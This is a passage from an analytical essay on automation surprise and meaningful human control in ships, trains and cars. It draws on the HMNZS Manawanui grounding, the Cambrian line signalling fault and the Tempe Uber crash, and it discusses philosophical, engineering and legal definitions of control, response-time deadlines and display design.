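The crew could tell that the ship was not responding to the controls, but this could have meant either that the thruster controls had failed or that the autopilot was steering. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* states that the crew mistakenly thought the thruster controls had failed.

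That explanation probably came easily to the two officers. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier, and about a minute before the failed turn they had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. The Court did not say that either event shaped their diagnosis.

The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship struck and heard that it was not stopping despite full power astern. That account was accurate but left out the autopilot. Like the captain who returned to the cockpit and heard about a fuel leak, this captain started from someone else's description of the problem and had almost no time to question it.

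The crew could have saved the ship without working out the real cause, because they thought the thrusters had failed, and the first step in the procedure for that fault was to take the ship out of autopilot. Nobody took this step until 18:27, when the recorder picked up someone asking whether to take it "out of auto". The crew regained control of the thrusters within seconds, but this was nearly 13 minutes after the officer first tried to turn, and the ship was already stuck on the reef. All 75 people on board abandoned it that evening, and it later caught fire, capsized and sank.

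The Court found no evidence of a steering or power failure and named a series of human errors as the direct cause. It also found problems that began long before the grounding. Neither the captain nor the supervising officer held the required certification for this ship. The officer in charge held it but had not completed the necessary courses. The survey team had produced no written plan, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system.

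The head of the navy accepted all the Court's recommendations in a minute from April 2025, released as the New Zealand Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026). By the time of that minute, the navy had reviewed its risk management, audited its training and updated its procedures for critical incidents, according to the Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025).

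The recommendations cover subjects such as training, procedures, staffing and lifesaving equipment but, surprisingly, not how the bridge shows who or what is steering. Several officers, including the captain, spent minutes trying to regain control without realising that the autopilot was on. Better training might have prevented this, but so might a display that made the mode impossible to overlook when someone moved the controls.

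### The Cambrian line

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no conventional signals beside the track. Since 2011 a computer has sent each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. A display in the cab shows these to the driver, and onboard equipment supervises the train's speed. Signallers at a control centre in Machynlleth can add temporary speed restrictions. Some of these restrictions protected level crossings where people needed more warning of an approaching train.

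According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the signalling computer restarted automatically on the evening of 19 October 2017 and failed to load these restrictions, but the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. Trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres per hour where the restriction was 30, but nobody was hurt.

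The signallers believed that the restrictions were in force, which was the only reasonable conclusion from their screen. Looking at it more carefully would have made them more confident. The system's designers had intended signallers to use the screen as an independent check that the data had loaded, but a single software fault could affect both the loading and the display.

A driver who knew the route noticed that long-standing restrictions were missing from the cab display and reported it. The absence of a restriction imposed the night before would have been much easier to miss. Signalling staff looked into the report and found that the fault affected several trains.

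The investigators recommended that Network Rail, which runs the railway's infrastructure, adopt a mandatory procedure for assuring the safety of critical software that it buys or modifies. This deals with the origin of the fault, whereas telling signallers to be more vigilant would have achieved nothing.

### Wrong frames and missing cues

In some of these cases, the operators had the information they needed but misread it, while in others it did not reach them. Noticing that something was wrong and finding out why also took very different lengths of time.

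| Case | Time until someone noticed something wrong | Time until someone identified the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | About a minute and a half after the throttles closed | The crew apparently never did |
| Tempe | About 4.6 seconds after the sensors first detected Herzberg | The operator had no time to |
| Manawanui | About a minute after the first attempt to turn | Nearly 13 minutes |
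| Cambrian line | Overnight | Investigators established it later |

The bridge crew of the Manawanui are the clearest example of a wrong frame. They quickly noticed that the ship was not responding, settled on a plausible explanation and acted on it. Everything they saw seemed to confirm that explanation. Checking the mode would have given them a reason to consider another.

The Cambrian signallers' frame was also wrong, but they had no usable cue. Their only evidence was false, so even great skill at questioning the frame would not have helped. The railway was lucky that the driver had separate evidence from remembering the route.

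When the throttles closed on flight 1951, the pilots were in much the same position as the signallers. The only direct sign of trouble was one word on a display, and idle thrust made sense at that moment. The autothrottle was, in Dekker and Woods's terms, wrong, strong and nearly silent. Once the speed fell below 144 knots, the pilots were closer to the position of the Manawanui's crew, because they had several good cues but missed them for 24 seconds. People who blame the pilots tend to focus on those 24 seconds, while people who blame the design tend to focus on the minute before.

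The Tempe collision fits the idea of automation surprise least well. The Uber operator was not following the drive closely enough to have a specific expectation, and when she looked up she had about a second to react to a person in the road. If a general expectation that the car would deal with pedestrians were enough, any failure of a machine that somebody relies on would count as an automation surprise, whether or not they noticed it.

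If she had been watching the road, she would have seen the car fail to slow down for someone crossing in front of it, which would have been an automation surprise. The NTSB judged that she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, though the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment show that this is not certain.

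## What does meaningful human control require?

The Uber operator at Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake pedal and could have used either at any moment. People began to use the term "meaningful human control" because having the controls within reach is not always enough to keep a person in control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A campaign group called Article 36 promoted it from 2013, and many governments took it up. Critics of these weapons worried that machines might not be able to tell soldiers from civilians. Some also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person dies, however good its judgement. A third worry was that if a machine did something that would otherwise be a war crime, there might be nobody whom a court could fairly convict,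 which is known as a responsibility gap. The first and third worries also apply to transport, because an automated car can misjudge what is in front of it and leave people arguing about whose fault it was. The second has no real counterpart, because transport systems are not meant to kill people.

Governments and campaigners agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one that engineers could design for. They argue that being present is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to do anything else. Even someone who deliberately influences the outcome may lack meaningful control if they misjudge what the machine can do.

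### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in trouble in the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to a reason they accept. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so a person and a car together can fail in the same two ways.

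Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of its environment. For the facts, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For a car and a pedestrian, the test has two parts:

- If someone were crossing the road, the car would register a person crossing.
- If nobody were crossing, it would not.

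A system can get many answers right and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They require a system to be reliable enough for its purpose, not perfect.

The car must then do what the relevant people, who need not include the driver, have reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to obey the traffic rules, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. A car that will not exceed the speed limit could therefore be under meaningful human control even if this frustrates the driver. A system can also meet the condition while serving a bad purpose. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for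 an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is "in the position to understand", both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because that inability traces back to a decision to drink. With complicated machines, responsibility often traces back to other people. Pilots should check that their aircraft will let them do their duty, but they must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

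Tracing fails when no one both understands a system and expects to answer for it. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, for example when a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take care of them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

### From philosophy to a driving simulator

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that engineers can change the road as well as the car. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. This is roughly how driverless metros work. They also said researchers would have to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do what the rules expect of them.

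Dutch researchers including Giulio Mecacci and Simeon Calvert developed the account for road traffic. One refinement distinguishes the driver's immediate reasons, such as wanting to overtake, from the more distant reasons of people like legislators and manufacturers. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also turned the two conditions into four properties that a designer could check:

1. People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits, and the system stays within them.
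2. The humans and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. The humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Each of the system's actions can be linked to a person who is aware of being responsible for it.

An automation surprise is a failure of the second property that somebody has noticed.

Earlier attempts to assess vehicles against these ideas relied on crash analyses or interviews. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana, Calvert, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct method. Researchers find a situation in which the driver's intention is likely to conflict with the automation, choose the properties that matter there, and turn each into questions for drivers. Then they compare the answers with what the drivers did.

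In one simulator experiment, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and used a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. Participants could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated drives, the car at some point headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would hit them unless the participant steered away. In half of the drives, the person and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time (shared control). In the other half, the automation steered alone until the person turned the wheel firmly enough to take over (traded control).

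People reacted much sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept further from a collision. They also tended to feel more in control, although George and colleagues treat the comparison of feelings as exploratory. But after allowing for the type of control, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make the driver feel more in charge. Participants also felt that the car understood them better when its steering opposed theirs less (slope −0.34, p = 0.001), even though it was following a recorded path that never adapted to anyone.

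George and colleagues predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour but confirmed only the one about feeling understood. The link with reaction time was the opposite of what they predicted. In 15 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as p = 0.014 about a fifth of the time, so the unexpected finding about slow reactions needs to be replicated. The participants were also less surprised than ordinary drivers would be, because the researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions and it went wrong on every automated drive.

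Even so, the study gives a good reason not to assess control by asking drivers whether they feel in control. George and colleagues say that a driver may report being in control while having little real power over the outcome.

### An engineering definition and a legal one

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) gives a non-philosophical definition of meaningful human control: the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. Johnsen also co-wrote the 2021 transport review.

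The definition uses "controlled" to explain "control", so most of its content comes from the practices that Johnsen and Park attach to it. They say designers should analyse the safety-critical tasks, check that the workload is neither overwhelming nor boring, test the system with its users, and build displays that show the situation "at a glance". Designers should also try to remove a hazard before relying on procedures and training. An auditor can check whether a company did these things much more easily than answer a question about moral reasons. But a system that avoided accidents very reliably could satisfy this definition even if nobody would be answerable when an accident happened. Such a system would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

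EU law uses a third idea, human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems such that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The people in charge must be able to deal with unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system with a button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness may not be enough, though, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment crashed despite knowing the car's limits.

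Johnsen and Park consider meaningful human control a more useful concept than oversight, because it also covers how an organisation arranges the work. A stop button is of little use if the company has given its only operator a job that nobody could do attentively for hours.

Article 14 does not apply yet, and it will not apply directly to cars when it does. High-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. But Article 14 is not one of the few articles of the Act that apply to one group of these products. The group includes motor vehicles, rail systems and marine equipment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* page.

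Human oversight requirements can still reach vehicles indirectly. The Act amends the laws for several transport sectors so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* page gives the wording for aviation security equipment. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, which analyses the original proposal, includes human oversight among the requirements that would feed into the approval of new vehicles. "Taking into account" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. A carmaker will therefore need to know the vehicle rules themselves, because a general statement that the AI Act requires human oversight could mislead it.

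### Who was responsible at Tempe?

The AI Act did not exist in 2018 and would not have applied in Arizona, but its standard can still serve as a comparison. By all three definitions, something seems to have been wrong with the control of the Uber car, but the definitions differ in what this implies about the people involved.

The car failed to track the facts, because its software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Nobody had a reason to want that.

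The one-second delay before braking is harder to judge. Uber's engineers wanted to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and the car did what they intended. It therefore tracked one of Uber's reasons, but in a way that endangered anyone in the road. Whether this breaches the tracking condition depends on whose reasons were relevant. Since the car was on a public road, a pedestrian's interest in staying alive seems clearly relevant.

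Under the tracing condition, responsibility leads partly to the operator. When she looked up, it was almost certainly too late, but she had chosen to look away, much as the drunk driver chose to drink. To be fully responsible, she would also have had to be in a position to understand what the car might miss. The system did not alert her when the delay began, so it did not help her understand that it was waiting. Uber's engineers knew about the delay because they had built it, and their design relied on the operator to take over during it. This looks much like the case of the weapon whose programmers relied on the commanders.

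Whether there was a responsibility gap depends on how strictly one reads the condition. Its wording requires only that someone be "in the position to understand". Somebody senior at Uber could have recognised that the delay was combined with a single operator and that they were responsible for the combination, even if perhaps nobody did. On that reading there was no gap, and responsibility traces to the company as well as the operator.

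Johnsen and Park would start with the design and the organisation. Uber had left one person to watch the car on a familiar route, with little supervision and no useful warning. They treat human error as the starting point of an investigation. They also say that operators should not be blamed, especially if the system or training is poor or the operator has less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. Taken literally, the time limit would excuse almost every driver who crashes. They presumably don't intend this, since they also endorse aviation's policy of not tolerating gross negligence, which might well include streaming a television show while supervising a test car.

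| Standard | The operator | Uber as a company | The designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Partly responsible for looking away, depending on what she could have known about the car | Responsible, if someone there could have understood both the risk and their own part in it | Responsible for a car that did not respond to people crossing, unless they reasonably believed that operators would make up for it |
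| Johnsen and Park | Her inattention needs explaining before anyone blames her | Failed to organise the work within human limits | Failed to design the system within human limits |
| Article 14 | No verdict on her guilt; she could override the car | Falls short as the developer, because the system did little to reveal its own failure | No separate verdict on individuals |

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber criminally, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

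### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Her idea is a serious objection to meaningful human control as a policy. If a rule says that a human must be responsible, the easiest way for a company to comply is to appoint one. The new shipping code's requirement for a human master in every mode could be met this way if the master is someone ashore who has many ships to watch and little idea of what each is doing.

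People may also accept responsibility too readily. George and colleagues found that participants felt fairly responsible under both types of control. They conclude that telling drivers in advance that they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have made it hard to fulfil that responsibility. A driver's sense of guilt is therefore poor evidence of who had control.

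Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good reply, since their condition requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm, and a name on a form does not satisfy it. They also warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control would be unfair and might be difficult for courts. The weak point is again "in the position to understand", because a company could claim that this describes anyone who had received the manual. Johnsen and Park's list of design practices is a useful protection, since an investigator can use it to ask whether the company gave the operator a job that a person could do.

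Under Elish's idea, the person nearest the crash can still be at fault, as the operator at Tempe was. The objection is to blaming only her, when other people had made it so likely that somebody's inattention would kill someone.

### Is the idea too vague to use?

Two people could accept the tracking condition but disagree about which reasons count, and so about whether the Uber car met it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit this. Philosophers who work within their account have also found it unclear in places, and Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve one ambiguity in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*.

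They defend this by saying that the answer should vary with the situation. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. A regulator can make the condition definite enough to use for a particular system by deciding whose reasons matter, which ones, and how reliably the system must respond to them. But the regulator then makes all the difficult moral choices, and the condition only lists them. The list is still useful, as nobody at Uber seems to have asked how the car would respond to a person crossing where there was no crosswalk.

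Tracking and tracing can also be measured to some extent. Engineers can test whether a car tracks pedestrians by putting dummies in many places, in different light and beside different objects, and recording what the car does. They can test one part of tracing by asking operators and designers to predict the system's behaviour and checking whether the predictions are right. The questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues was a test of this kind, and most of the airline pilots who took it could not properly explain the hardest case. An airline could not claim on that evidence that its pilots understood that part of the system, though an engineer at the manufacturer might understand it.

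Neither test measures whether people understand that they are responsible for the outcome. George and colleagues asked drivers a single question about feeling responsible, and did not try to measure whether an investigator could later trace responsibility to anyone.

### Do the two conditions match two kinds of barrier?

Hoem and colleagues tried to connect the philosophy to ordinary safety engineering with a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is a hazardous situation, such as a car heading for a pedestrian. On the left are the faults and events that could lead to it, with barriers to stop them, and on the right are the possible consequences, with measures to limit the harm. They place tracking on the left, reasoning that a human can always step in before the danger arises. They place tracing on the right, reasoning that a person who understands the system will know how to limit the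 consequences.

The cases don't fit this neatly. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. That belongs on the right because it limits harm, but it also clearly improves tracking, since the car now responds to a person in its path and to the reason for slowing down even when it can't avoid hitting them. Boeing's safety review board, which discussed the 737's altimeter problem about five years before the crash at Schiphol, belongs on the left, but its members were in a position to understand the system and to act, which is what tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to prevent unwanted outcomes as well as to help find someone to blame.

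Tracking is also different from a human's ability to step in. A driverless metro that stops for an obstacle responds to the right fact and the right reason, with nobody on board to intervene. The bow-tie would work better if engineers asked what each barrier on either side responds to, and who understands it well enough to answer for it. Uber relied most on the operator's attention, and both answers for that barrier would have been worrying.

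### Can a surprised operator be in control?

The best case for saying yes is that a machine can surprise its operator by doing what the operator would want. In the earlier example of the master ashore, the ship may turn unexpectedly to avoid a fishing boat that the master has not noticed. It is then responding to a fact and to a reason the master shares. A rule that operators must never be surprised would exclude any automation that detects things people miss, and detecting such things is one of the main reasons for having automation. The rule would also reward inattention, because operators who are not following what the machine does, like the passengers who watched videos on the Dutch motorway, are seldom surprised.

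The grounding of the Manawanui is the best case against treating an engineer's understanding of a system as enough for meaningful human control. The officer in charge had authority over the ship, working thrusters and good reason to turn away from the reef, but the ship did not respond to that reason because the autopilot was on. Some engineer no doubt understood the autopilot perfectly, but a definition that counted the ship as meaningfully controlled on that basis would be of no use to the 75 people on board.

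These arguments are partly about different things. In the fishing boat example, the system as a whole follows human reasons although the operator is briefly puzzled. On the Manawanui, the puzzled operator was the last person who could prevent the harm. Someone assessing a ship's design may reasonably look at the whole system, but when safety depends on the operator, the understanding of people elsewhere cannot make up for the operator's lack of control.

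Meaningful human control does not always require the operator to understand what caused the surprise. The captain with the false airspeed warning regained control by flying by hand, without ever finding out what was wrong. The Manawanui's crew could have regained control before the ship reached the reef by switching off the autopilot, even if they had still believed that the thrusters were faulty. A surprised operator can therefore keep meaningful control if there is a dependable way to put the machine into a state they understand, and if they use it before the harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not mention how long that may take, but Johnsen and Park count it in minutes.

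## How much time does a surprised operator need, and can design provide it?

A ship's officer can safely sleep while the automation steers only if any problem that needs the officer leaves enough time for them to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation. Rødseth, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean and co-author of the 2021 transport review, turned this into a design rule called constrained autonomy. The rule appears in a chapter of Johnsen and Porathe's *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations* (2021).

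Under the rule, people can leave control to the automation only while the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time. The response deadline is the time within which a human must act to prevent harm. The maximum response time is the longest a human needs to notice an alert, understand the situation and act.

An operator's maximum response time depends on how the crew organises its work. Rødseth's indicative figures range from tens of seconds for an operator who is already supervising to tens of minutes for one who is asleep elsewhere. The deadline for responding depends on the situation, and when several automated tasks are under way, the shortest deadline applies to the whole ship. For example, a ship might have an hour before it has to change course, but if somebody must deal with its engine within five minutes, its deadline is five minutes.

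### The operational envelope

To apply the rule, designers need to know which situations the automation can manage. The operational envelope is the set of situations a system must handle, with responsibility for each assigned to the automation or to a human. It takes in the weather, the traffic, the phase of the voyage and any failures that designers can foresee. Rødseth divides it into four regions:

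| Region | What the automation can do | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Handle everything alone | Nothing |
| Autonomous control | Run unaided for at least a known time | Be able to respond before the deadline |
| Operator and automation | Handle some situations, with no known deadline | Supervise, ready to take over |
| Operator exclusive | Assist, but not control the ship safely | Control the ship |

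Fallback states lie outside the envelope and are for failures that nobody foresaw or an operator who does not respond. In one of these states, the ship might stop in the water.

The designers of a ship in the "autonomous control" region have set limits, such as a maximum distance from the planned route, and the system can detect when the ship is approaching them. The ship need not be more capable than one that requires constant supervision. A ship of that second kind also has limits, but nobody knows exactly where they are, so its operator has to guess how long it is safe to be away.

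Rødseth warns that a deadline may be impossible to define for some AI, because nobody can predict whether it will find a workable solution or how soon. A car that learned to steer from data might therefore need a driver who watches all the time, unless it can drive without one.

### Three and a half minutes at sea, three seconds on the road

The figures in the next two examples are illustrative. Two ships are heading straight for each other at a combined 24 knots, and the automation detects the danger when they are 2 nautical miles apart. They will meet in 2/24 of an hour, or 5 minutes. If it takes 90 seconds to turn clear, the operator has to start the turn within 3.5 minutes:

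response deadline = 5 minutes − 1.5 minutes = 3.5 minutes

An operator who can respond within 2 minutes has 1.5 minutes to spare, but one who needs 10 minutes would not be ready until 5 minutes after the collision. To give the slower operator enough time, the automation would have to sound the alarm 11.5 minutes before the ships meet, when they are 4.6 nautical miles apart. Some ships at that distance would have turned away anyway, so the operator would also get out of bed for unnecessary alarms.

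Now take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) whose driver gets 150 metres' warning of a stationary obstacle. The car would reach it in 5 seconds. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

d = v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

That leaves the driver 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, to start braking. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, the driver has about 1.3 seconds. On the dry road, a driver who responds in 2 seconds stops 26 metres short of the obstacle, while one who takes 4 seconds hits it at 49 miles per hour.

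A ship's crew can often gain time by slowing down or looking further ahead, but a car driver has much less scope to do so. Giving the driver 2 minutes would require more than 3.6 kilometres of warning.

### A deadline that must not jump

Rødseth sets three formal requirements for the autonomous control region. If D(t) is the response deadline at time t and R is the maximum response time, then:

1. D(t) is always known and greater than zero.
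2. D(t) − D(t + Δt) ≤ Δt, so the deadline never shrinks faster than time passes.
3. The system alerts the operator to take over when D(t) falls to R.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose the deadline is 15 minutes away and the operator, who needs 10 minutes, is asleep. A minute later a fishing boat comes out from behind an island, and the deadline is suddenly 3 minutes away. The alarm sounds at once, but the operator needed it 7 minutes earlier. If the deadline never jumped closer like this, an alarm 10 minutes before it would always leave enough time. To guarantee that, designers must allow for a boat behind every island, perhaps by having the ship slow down wherever its sensors cannot reach far enough.

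The numbers are easy to get wrong. In Rødseth's own example, the crew needs up to 10 minutes, and the system alerts them no later than 5 minutes before another ship's closest approach. The chapter requires a 10-minute deadline at that point, but unless the automatic evasive manoeuvres delay the closest approach, the crew could arrive 5 minutes after it.

A more basic limitation is that constrained autonomy can make a handover safer only when the system recognises that it is reaching a limit. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a deadline calculated from the false height would have been wrong too.

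Rødseth also suggests that operators would trust automation more consistently if it always alerted them in time, but leaves it to human factors researchers to test this.

### Where the response times come from

How well the rule works depends on the maximum response time that designers put into it. Johnsen and Park say that an operator typically needs between 2 and 10 minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The 10 minutes comes from dividing an hour by six, the number of high-priority alarms an operator can handle in an hour under the alarm guideline EEMUA 191. But six alarms an hour is a limit on workload. An operator who usually deals with an alarm in 3 minutes might be unable to handle more than six an hour alongside other work, and a single baffling alarm could take the whole hour.

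The 2-minute figure comes from US Airways flight 1549, which hit a flock of birds shortly after take-off, lost all engine power and came down on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park say the pilots took 2 minutes to decide what to do, and regard this as an exceptional minimum. The figure reflects only one crew, which was very successful. The crew's problem was also desperate but not especially puzzling, since the pilots did not have to work out why a computer was doing something strange.

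Johnsen and Park add that the radar plotting aids ships use to avoid collisions take 1 to 3 minutes to identify a problem, and argue that we cannot expect people to be quicker. This does not follow, because the equipment has to track another ship for a while to calculate its course, whereas an officer may see at a glance that a ferry is leaving its berth. But the equipment's delay does leave the operator less time. If the radar in the earlier example first picked up the other ship at 2 nautical miles and took 3 minutes to identify the danger, the operator would have 30 seconds left instead of 3.5 minutes.

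Johnsen and Park acknowledge that driving is different because it is a more structured task. Drivers must often respond in seconds, and some are not alert enough to do so. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) cites research in which people using highly automated driving looked at the road 30 to 70% less. In another study, people fell asleep on a test track although the researchers had warned them that the system might fail. In a third, participants could not keep the car on the road when the automation failed just before a curve. These studies are good evidence that drivers can have too little time to respond, but designers cannot learn from them how much time would be enough.

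A real surprise can also last longer than the few minutes available to respond. HMNZS Manawanui grounded 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn. The crew had less time than that to respond, and they missed the deadline by more than 9 minutes.

Designers cannot set a maximum time for finding the right explanation, because some crews, like the one with the false airspeed warning, never find it. They can more realistically set one for a simple action that works whatever the cause, such as switching off the autopilot, and then measure how long crews take to do it without advance warning. The tests have to include slow crews and night watches, because the rule depends on the longest time, which an average would hide. Johnsen and Park point out that night work increases the risk of accidents, so a response time measured at midday may underestimate the time needed at three in the morning.

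### Can a better display save time?

Clearer mode displays are the most obvious remedy. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class that Carsten and Martens reviewed, a steering wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the steering function was on but not working properly. Drivers watching the road, as they should, could easily miss the change and notice the problem only when the car drifted. A sound would have given them a better chance to respond in time.

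Carsten and Martens want drivers to be able to check with one short glance whether a function is active. They also want cars to show what the automation can currently handle, such as a lane change or a roundabout, because they doubt that an SAE level means much to a driver. They base this on a review of existing designs and did not test how much time a better one would save, but a grey symbol with no sound still seems hard to justify.

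Showing what the automation is about to do might also save time. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested this idea with an experimenter playing the part of the automation. The experimenter used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, switching targets from time to time. Ten participants watched the cursor and the targets, and pressed a key to show which target they thought the experimenter was following.

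The joystick controlled the cursor's speed, so its movements indicated where the cursor was going before the cursor got there. In a mathematical model of the task, an observer who used both the joystick and the cursor estimated the target's position with about 30% less error than one who used the cursor alone. The participants' results were less impressive:

| Access to the joystick's movements | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
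|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Could see a joystick moving | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Could feel it moving under their hand | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only significant difference in accuracy was between seeing the joystick and feeling it. Even that is uncertain, because the experimenter tracked the targets worst when participants could see the joystick, which made the participants' task harder. Recognising a target a tenth of a second sooner is also very different from explaining a surprise. But the result fits the driving experiment by George and colleagues, in which people reacted much sooner when they could continuously feel the automation's steering through the wheel.

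Ecological interface design, a more ambitious approach, shows people the limits of their situation directly, so that they can see their options without working them out. For example, a ship's chart might shade every heading that leads to a collision, so the officer would only have to choose one outside the shading. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, who developed the approach, distinguished quick responses based on skills and rules from slow reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Carsten and Martens want car displays to spare drivers the slow reasoning as far as possible.

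That makes sense when a driver has 3 seconds, though they support it with argument, not an experimental comparison. An ecological display also depends on accurate data. Given the same false data, it would have misled the Cambrian line signallers just as their screen did.

Limits on the number of alarms are meant to help operators find the alarm that matters. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited offshore alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it criticised all but one installation. They also describe accidents on the ships Sjøborg and Viking Sky, where crews did not understand or resolve several alarms and the ships then lost power or propulsion. Poor alarms can contribute to an accident, but we cannot tell from the audit or the accidents how much faster people would respond under a limit of six alarms an hour. A company could also meet such a limit by silencing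 the wrong alarms.

### When more information makes things worse

A driver supervising a car at SAE Level 2 mainly needs to know what the car has failed to detect. The Tesla display that Carsten and Martens reviewed showed the lane markings and surrounding vehicles that the car had detected. A driver would have to compare the display with the road to discover that the car had missed a motorcycle, and would be looking away from the road for part of that time. Carsten and Martens judge that such a display is better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene, and that it might suit Levels 3 and 4 better.

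The form of the information matters too. Some of Gilbert and colleagues' participants ignored the joystick they could see, or found it distracting. They were already watching a cursor and three targets, whereas they had no other task for the hand that felt the joystick.

A possible solution is to vary the amount of information according to how busy the operator is. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, proposes a system that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could prevent overload, but it also creates another way to surprise the operator. An operator used to seeing the predicted track of every nearby ship might not realise that the display had dropped some to reduce clutter, which would be an indirect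 mode change.

### One person, several ships

Remote supervisors cannot feel the ship turn or hear the engine, and they may have other ships to watch. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and judges whether to take over, from one who stands by until the system alerts them. An operator on standby can cover more ships but starts with less knowledge of the one that needs help. Their review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when the time available to take over is also likely to matter most.

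The maximum response time also stops being a property of the person alone. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone supervises ten ships, each of which needs 10 minutes of help about once every 10 hours, at random times. That is only one call an hour. But while the supervisor is helping one ship, the chance that at least one of the other nine calls is:

1 − e^(−9 × 1/10 × 1/6) ≈ 14%

Here 1/10 is the number of calls per ship per hour, and 1/6 of an hour is the 10 minutes the supervisor is busy with each call. The second ship may have to wait almost 10 minutes before its own 10 minutes of help begin, so a designer should allow for a response time of 20 minutes rather than 10, or 30 if three ships call at once. The calculation assumes that calls are independent. A storm or a lost radio link could make many ships call together, and the result would then be far too optimistic.

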